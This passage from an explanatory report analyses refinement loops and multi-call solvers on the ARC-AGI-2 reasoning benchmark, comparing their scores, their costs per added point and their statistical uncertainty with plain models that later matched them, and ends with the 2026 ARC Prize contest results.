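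Leaks of the semi-private tasks are a separate risk. ARC Prize checks for them by comparing public and semi-private scores over time, because a shrinking gap can mean that models are becoming as familiar with the hidden tasks as with the public ones. Poetiq's seven-point drop from public to semi-private tasks is therefore mildly reassuring about leaks, although it makes the public score less trustworthy.

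### The solver and the "meta-system"

A high score on hidden puzzles also doesn't show whether the method works on other tasks. One observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq agreed that the solver was specialised but said the "meta-system" behind it was built for general use. Poetiq says the meta-system designs solvers like this one on top of existing language models, without training new ones.

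The reply concedes the point about the solver, whose loop needs example pairs with known answers. Most practical problems don't come with them. The claim about the meta-system is harder to assess because Poetiq has not published that system. The repository contains the finished solver, which is all that ARC Prize tested. The score doesn't show how much of the design came from an automated system and how much from Poetiq's staff, and the $30.57 excludes the cost of the design work.

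The timing partly supports Poetiq's account. The voting code dates from 30 October 2025, three weeks before the announcement, and the company says it had the solver working with Gemini 3 within hours of the model's release. This suggests the solver can switch models easily, though switching to a different kind of task is a much bigger step.

Such automatic design is plausible. Chollet and colleagues describe the loops they had seen so far as domain-specific, but they point to GEPA and DSPy, two tools that improve prompts automatically, as a route to general loops wherever software can check the results. In January 2026 Poetiq announced $45.8 million in funding, with the ARC-AGI-2 result as its main evidence for a product meant to improve any language model on any task. A proper test of that claim would give the meta-system an unfamiliar type of problem, have outsiders score the resulting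 solver on hidden cases, and include the cost of producing the solver.

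## How much the loop adds, and how plain models caught up

A score such as Poetiq's 54% includes tasks that the base model would have solved without the refinement loop. Measuring what the loop adds requires comparing the same base model's score and cost with and without it.

### One model, with and without a loop

In the table, the cost per added point is the extra cost per task divided by the percentage points gained. The plain Grok 4 figures come from Kellogg's (2025) leaderboard comparison in *Bluesky Thread*, and the plain Gemini 3 Pro figures come from ARC Prize. Imbue ran its three comparisons itself in February 2026.

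| Base model | Loop | Tasks | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost per added point | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Pang | Hidden | 16.0% to 26.0% | $2.17 to $3.97 | $0.18 | $14 to $15 |
| Grok 4 | Berman | Hidden | 16.0% to 29.4% | $2.17 to $30.40 | $2.11 | $14 to $103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | Hidden | 31% to 54% | $0.81 to $30.57 | $1.29 | $3 to $57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Imbue | Public | 12.1% to 34.0% | unknown to $2.67 | at most $0.12 | unknown to $8 |
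| Gemini 3 Flash | Imbue | Public | 34.0% to 61.4% | about $0.23 to $2.42 | about $0.08 | about $0.70 to $4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Imbue | Public | 88.1% to 95.1% | unknown to $8.71 | at most $1.24 | unknown to $9 |

Imbue gives no cost for the plain models, so the two "at most" figures are based on a cost of zero for them. The $0.23 for Gemini 3 Flash is its leaderboard price on hidden tasks, as listed in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

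The loops raised all six scores, but the cost per added point varied about 26-fold. Multiplying that cost by 100 gives the cost of each extra solved task: $211 with Berman's loop, $129 with Poetiq's, $18 with Pang's and about $8 with Imbue's on Gemini 3 Flash. Wherever the plain model's cost is known, the loop also raised the average cost per solved task, because the tasks that the plain model misses are expensive to solve.

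Points gained can understate what a loop does for a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 11.9 points left to gain, and Imbue's loop gained 59% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 gained 42% and 25% of their remaining points. But these results are from the public set. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% there without the loop, and the best plain score on the official leaderboard at the time was 84.6%, so the model must have done at least 3.5 points better on public tasks than on hidden ones. Imbue submitted its system for a hidden test, but ARC Prize had paused new community entries.

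Imbue also tried rules written only in English, as Berman had done. It saw no significant gain in accuracy and a large increase in cost, which further supports Pang's choice of Python.

Poetiq's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest a higher cost per added point than any in the table. The plain model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. If Poetiq's version scored about 54% at $60, each added point cost about $3.50 per task.

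### What 120 tasks can tell apart

If a system has a probability *p* of solving each of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On 120 tasks this is 4.2 points for Berman's 29.4% and 4.0 points for Pang's 26.0%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 5.8 points. The observed difference is 3.4 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

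That calculation ignores that both systems faced the same tasks, and accounting for this could make the comparison more precise. But Berman's four-task lead is weak evidence even in the best case, where Berman's system solved everything Pang's did plus four more. If each of those four tasks was equally likely to be solved by either system alone, the same system would solve all four one time in eight.

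An outside rerun also shows that a single score measures a system only roughly. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) ran Berman's solver on the public tasks and got 26.6%, which is 2.8 points below the verified score and well within the margin of error.

The loops' gains over plain models are more certain, though some are more certain than others. Poetiq's 23-point gain is 3.7 times the standard error of the difference, and Berman's 13.4-point gain is 2.5 times. Pang's 10-point gain is only 1.9 times, so his loop probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

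### Giving the plain model the same budget

The table compares loops with plain models, most of which cost far less per task. Poetiq's $30.57 per task would pay for about 38 plain runs of Gemini 3 Pro, and Berman's $30.40 would pay for 14 of Grok 4. A fairer control would spend the same money on independent runs and submit the two most common answers. Any remaining advantage would then come from how the loop used its calls rather than from a larger budget.

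None of the six comparisons includes that control. The objection applies least to Pang's result, because his $3.97 would buy fewer than two plain runs of Grok 4, or about three if we include the estimated cost of his library.

Another way to spend the money is to let the model reason for longer. In the leaderboard figures that Land lists, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% at $1.39 per task on its High setting and 52.9% at $1.90 on X-High. That is about five cents per added point, less than any loop in the table. But GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72, so its extra 1.3 points cost more than $10 each, and they could easily be chance. Because a bigger budget doesn't reliably help a plain model, we can't know what the control would score without running it.

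### What revision contributes

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) removed parts of a harness to see which ones mattered. They tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Method | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (public) | Cost per task |
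|---|---|---|
| One call, grid only | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One call, written reasoning before the grid | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The single calls had one attempt per task and the two harnesses had two. This matters little, since the pipeline still scored 54.75% with one attempt.

In the pipeline, five copies of the model study the examples and write notes on the patterns they see. Five more copies read all the notes, and each writes a Python program. If a program reproduces at least half of the examples but not all, the harness sends it back once for repair, along with its errors. Removing this repair step lowered the score by 0.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.25. Removing the scratchpad in which the program writers reasoned lowered it by 5.75 points. The small effect of repair is consistent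 with Berman's 2024 trial, in which four generations of functions solved three more tasks out of 60 than one generation did.

When a rule keeps failing, the orchestrator lets the model request fresh notes and list the ideas it has already ruled out, as well as repair the program. In one task, all five of the pipeline's programs used an arithmetic rule that fitted every example but failed the test. One of the orchestrator's five program writers requested new notes and found the correct geometric rule.

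The orchestrator beat the pipeline by 9.75 points (confidence interval 6.5 to 13.25). On 31 of the 45 tasks that only the orchestrator solved, the winning program followed a request for new notes. Moghe and Chin conclude that repair gets stuck when the underlying idea is wrong and that a new idea is what helps. That is plausible, but the orchestrator also cost two and a half times as much and allowed many more rounds of repair. Going from two note writers to five had raised the pipeline's best score from 52.75% to 57.5%, so spending the orchestrator's budget on still more note writers would have been a useful control.

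Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a solver that generates up to 29 candidate answers per task in separate attempts, with 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls give the model the grids as text, some give it slightly distorted images of them, and others have it write code. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the solver skips the rest. GPT-5.2 then judges the candidates in three more calls, each time reviewing the reasoning behind all of them and ranking two answers.

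ARC Prize measured this solver at 72.9% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $38.99 per task. On the public tasks, Land reports 76.1% at $19.69 and attributes much of the difference in cost to failed calls that the solver had to repeat.

Land found that iterative refinement reduced the variety of hypotheses and made results worse. The evidence is informal, and the two methods Land rejected did not test a candidate on the examples and return its errors, as the loops of Berman, Pang and Poetiq do. In one, a first call wrote a hint for a second call. The other split the work into identifying objects, finding the transformation and solving the task. Land did not compare independent attempts with sequential refinement at equal cost, because a full run costs about $2,400.

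The solver's two runs are a rough test of how much repair helps. On the public tasks, 11 of the 29 candidates could run their code and fix it. The hidden test used an OpenAI privacy mode that disabled this, so those candidates had to write their programs in one attempt. The hidden score was 3.2 points lower, well within the 5.6-point error on the difference. Losing repair did not clearly lower the score, but this is weak evidence because the tasks differed and some calls failed.

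Land's full solver got 128 of the 167 public test inputs right. Submitting the two most common answers from the same independent attempts would have got 120 right, or 72%. The judges recovered seven correct minority answers and composed one correct grid that no attempt had produced.

Land's result is weak evidence that different models contribute strategies that repeated sampling of one model can't, though *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, interprets it that way. GPT-5.2 supplied most of the candidates, and Land never ran the solver with a model removed. The evidence for mixing formats is better. Of the 130 test inputs that received all 29 candidates, six were solved only by image candidates, seven only by code candidates and two only by text candidates.

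### Plain models reach the same scores

Plain models soon matched the high scores of refinement systems on ARC-AGI-2. The table pairs each system with a plain model that later reached its score. Aigazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings* gives the GPT-5.4 result.

| Refinement or multi-call system | Score | Cost per task | Plain model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
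| Berman, September 2025 | 29.4% | $30.40 | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | 54% | $30.57 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land, February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 | GPT-5.4, by April 2026 | 74.0% | $1 to $2 |

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq within days at half the cost. The ordinary GPT-5.2 at X-High came within 1.1 points of Poetiq at a sixteenth of the cost. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task. About four months earlier, the score available for roughly that price was 53%.

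Some of that rise may come from training on ARC-like puzzles, which ARC Prize suspects is helping models on both editions. That would make the scores a poorer guide to progress on unfamiliar problems, though it wouldn't change the practical choice for someone who wants these puzzles solved.

### ARC Prize's forecast

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general improvements from refinement and harnesses would eventually move "behind the API", meaning into the commercial models. It also expected the highest accuracy on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and checks in outside code.

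The plain models' scores fit the first prediction but don't confirm it. A model would score higher if it had learned to propose, check and revise ideas in its own reasoning, but better training alone could also raise its score. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-5.2, though according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, it cited improvements "across the board, including in pretraining".

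The second prediction held at least into February 2026, when Imbue's loop still added seven points to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imbue also mentions that Confluence Lab reported a score of 97.9% on the public set that week, at $11.77 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to these puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and 70.3% with the standard one.

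### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Chen also won the contest's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

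ARC Prize says contest entries, which run offline, can use $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Like the costs of Berman's, Pang's and Poetiq's systems, this figure excludes earlier training, but it is based on computing time, while theirs are based on retail model prices.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which usually means adjusting a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. ARC Prize's use of "refinement" includes loops that adjust a model's weights this way. Berman's, Pang's and Poetiq's loops leave the model unchanged and revise its candidate rules. The published results don't show whether any of the four teams did the same.

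A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, beat the 2025 loops. It scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, which ARC Prize calculates on the semi-private set. Berman's system had scored 29.4% on that set with Grok 4.
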